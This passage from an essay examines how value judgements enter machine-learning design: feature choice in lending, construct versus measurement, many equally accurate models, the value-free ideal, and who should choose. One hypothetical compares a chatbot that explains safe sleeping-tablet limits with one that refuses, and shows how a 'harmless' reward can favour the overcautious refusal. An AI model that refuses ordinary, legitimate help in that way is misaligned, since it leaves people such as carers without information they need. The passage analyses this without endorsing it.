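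The change affected who might get a loan. Matching gave nearly everyone some chance, because the company would look for the dealer most likely to accept them, but it also reproduced any prejudices in dealers' earlier decisions. The cut-off could exclude everyone below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed, but it might also introduce dealers to customers they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly better, since that depends on whether one cares more about people's chances of a loan or about correcting dealers' biases.

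Cost, law and convenience also determined which features were used. US law prevented the company from obtaining exact credit scores without people's consent. Free tax statistics by postcode didn't improve the predictions, and the team decided against buying a commercial dataset because it couldn't tell in advance whether the data would help. A business analyst complained that two people could have the same age, income and housing costs but very different credit scores, which is a practical example of the equal-features problem. The company eventually halted the project.

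The team never explicitly debated the ethics of its choices. This supports the words "knowingly or not" in the conclusion, but the evidence comes from only one company. Most of the decisions were also about what to predict rather than which features to use, though the two are closely connected because whether a feature is useful depends on the target.

### Names that describe and approve

After choosing a measurement, a designer still has to name it. Words such as "harmless" and "creditworthy" both describe something and express approval of it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of predicting creditworthiness by predicting the probability of a missed payment. This is a reasonable definition for a lender, but calling someone "not creditworthy" also suggests that they don't deserve a loan, which a probability can't establish.

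In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, the idea people want to measure, from the procedure used to measure it. Sometimes people agree on the construct but the procedure is faulty. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, for example, measured monthly income over a period that began when a person made their claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall into one period, and the system would calculate their monthly income as £2,000. This is clearly a mistake, because people agree on what a monthly wage is.

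Other disputes that look equally technical are about what a concept means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that competing mathematical definitions of fairness often reflect different beliefs about what fairness is, and that people should debate these differences openly as disagreements about values. Hiding them in formulas makes it harder for those affected to take part in the debate.

"Harmless" can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a woman who looks after her father asks a chatbot how many of his sleeping tablets would be too many. Reply A gives the daily limit, describes the signs of an overdose and explains when to call an ambulance. Reply B declines to discuss doses and refers her to a pharmacist. Suppose also that for every 10,000 people who ask, reply B is followed by ten accidental overdoses, while reply A is followed by two, plus one deliberate poisoning by someone who used the information.

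| Definition of "harmless" | Reply A | Reply B | More harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains nothing that could help someone hurt a person | Fails | Passes | B |
| Is followed by as few injuries as possible | 3 injuries | 10 injuries | A |

A reward model with a positive weight on "harmless" would favour B under one definition and A under the other, but its published formula would look the same. The definitions differ on whether an injury that a reply helps to cause should count for more than one it fails to prevent. Better research could correct the figures of three and ten, but it couldn't settle that question.

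A designer can avoid some of this by choosing a plainer name, such as "gives no information about doses". People reading the formula would then know what earns points. Whether a chatbot should be rewarded for it would still be a moral question, but readers could see the designer's answer in the weight and question it. This works less well when a language model judges whether each reply is "harmless", because the model may apply a definition that nobody has written down.

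### Can an algorithm or an accuracy score decide?

Even when software selects the features, somebody decides which candidates the software can select from, what it should predict and how long the list may be. This is also true of features found by sparse autoencoders. Automatic selection does, however, stop a designer from slipping in a favourite feature without evidence.

The selected features may also depend on chance. Breiman warns that when software cuts 15 variables to four, a slight change in the data may produce a different four. Averaging many such models makes predictions more stable and often more accurate, but the average can use far more than four variables, so it doesn't give people a short list to read.

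A designer who accepts whatever list of features the software returns hasn't judged that savers deserve loans more than settled residents do. Black and colleagues call a decision arbitrary if someone makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing there was anything to decide, and random if someone deliberately leaves it to chance. In the arbitrary case, "value judgement" seems too strong a term for what the designer did, which was to make a choice with moral consequences without examining them. Once the designer knows that other lists would work equally well, keeping the first one is a judgement, if only that the differences aren't worth looking into.

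Another objection is that accuracy should decide which features to use. Often it can, and nothing in the argument justifies choosing a list that predicts badly when a better one is available. According to a theorem described by Black and colleagues, models must become more alike as they approach the best possible predictor, which seems to imply a single right answer. They add that real models are usually too far from this ideal for the theorem to help, and that more complex models can disagree more because they are more sensitive to random choices during training.

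The theorem also assumes a fixed set of features, and each set has its own best possible predictor. Since a model doesn't have to use an extra feature, someone who cared only about accuracy would keep every feature that might help, and would have no reason to want a transparent model with few features.

Deciding how small a difference in accuracy counts as a tie is also partly a moral question. Black and colleagues note that the answer depends on how people will use the model. A difference of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more wrong decisions per million, which may be trivial for recommending films but serious for diagnosing cancer.

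Even perfect predictions would sometimes leave a choice about whom to select. If 25 qualified people apply for ten places, there are more than 3.2 million ways to fill them with qualified people. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that, when places are scarce, having many equally good models may therefore bring fewer of the benefits researchers had hoped for, such as less discrimination.

### Reporting the alternatives

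The most serious objection is that analysts can describe the options and leave the choice to someone else. It comes from defenders of the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by stating their uncertainties openly and wording their findings carefully. Its example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

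Rudner had anticipated a version of this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports only that a hypothesis has a probability of p has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Critics were not convinced. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that they had a point but defends Rudner's conclusion with a stronger version of the argument, which allows for other ways of communicating results. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies to Betz, arguing that even the IPCC has to translate scientific claims for its audience.

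Reporting alternative feature sets is partly practical. The lender's analyst could give a manager the table of four rules without recommending any of them. With 142,506 possible lists, the analyst couldn't show them all, but a range like the one Fisher and colleagues calculated can summarise many models in two numbers. The analyst would still have to decide what to report about each rule. The lender's table has a column for the number of reliable people each rule refuses but none for the number of newcomers, and a manager who saw only that table might never think to ask about them.

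Even if Betz is right that the analyst can remain neutral, the manager must still pick a rule before the lender can decide on anyone's application, and a developer must pick one reward before training a chatbot. The objection therefore only moves the value judgement from the analyst to someone else.

Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, worries that if scientists may let values influence which hypotheses they accept, it becomes hard to condemn practices such as distorting results to please a funder. A lender might similarly pick the features that earn it the most money and defend this as a legitimate value judgement.

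The argument about features allows values to decide only between lists of features that the evidence leaves roughly tied, and a value judgement can still be a bad one. A lender could also stretch the meaning of "roughly tied" to include the list it prefers. This would be harder if the lender stated the acceptable loss of accuracy before comparing the lists, or published the lists it rejected.

### Who should choose

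Experts are best placed to judge whether a feature is predictive and soundly measured. A readable model makes their knowledge easier to use. When Rudin and colleagues predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than a simple formula, and power engineers who could follow the formula pointed out problems in the data. But knowing how to measure harm doesn't give an engineer or a doctor special authority to decide which harms matter most.

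People who live with the results have a better claim to decide which features to include, and they may know of values that experts would miss. But people forget to list many of their own objectives, so their input will also be incomplete. Surveys have found that people disagree about which inputs are fair, so any process that consults them needs a way to settle disputes.

Legislators have some democratic authority to decide which features a model may use, and their rules bind companies that would rather not consult anyone. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that lenders, landlords and employers should have a duty to look for equally good models that discriminate less. Such a duty has become harder to establish in American lending since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned the effects test, under which a practice could count as discrimination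 because of its effects, even without intent. Laws are better suited to forbidding a feature in every credit score than to setting the criteria for a chatbot's medical advice, because those criteria may differ for every question.

These roles can be combined. Legislators could rule out certain features, affected people could name what the model should value, and experts could propose measurements and report what effect each list of features would have. There is little evidence on how well such a division works for choosing features, but a few projects have tried related methods.

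In a 2019 study, people affected by a service that transports donated food built computational models of their own views on how to balance fairness and efficiency. The models then voted on their behalf on how to match donations with recipients. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness. Building a model this way lets people decide how much each feature counts, but whether they also choose the features depends on who writes the initial list.

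*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 papers whose authors described their approach as participatory, and included interviews with 12 of those authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. A group that sets the weights in a formula whose features have already been chosen is consulted in the same limited way.

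*Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, by the non-profit ECNL, describes more recent pilots with Discord, on tools for teenagers' online safety, and with Amsterdam's city government, on bicycles that carry an image-recognition system. ECNL says that people should join early enough to influence decisions and should be able to see what their contributions changed. Timing is especially important for features. If carers join a medical chatbot project after its developers have fixed the criteria and collected the ratings, they can ask for more weight on helpfulness. But adding a criterion for leaving decisions to the family would mean paying for new ratings and retraining the reward model.
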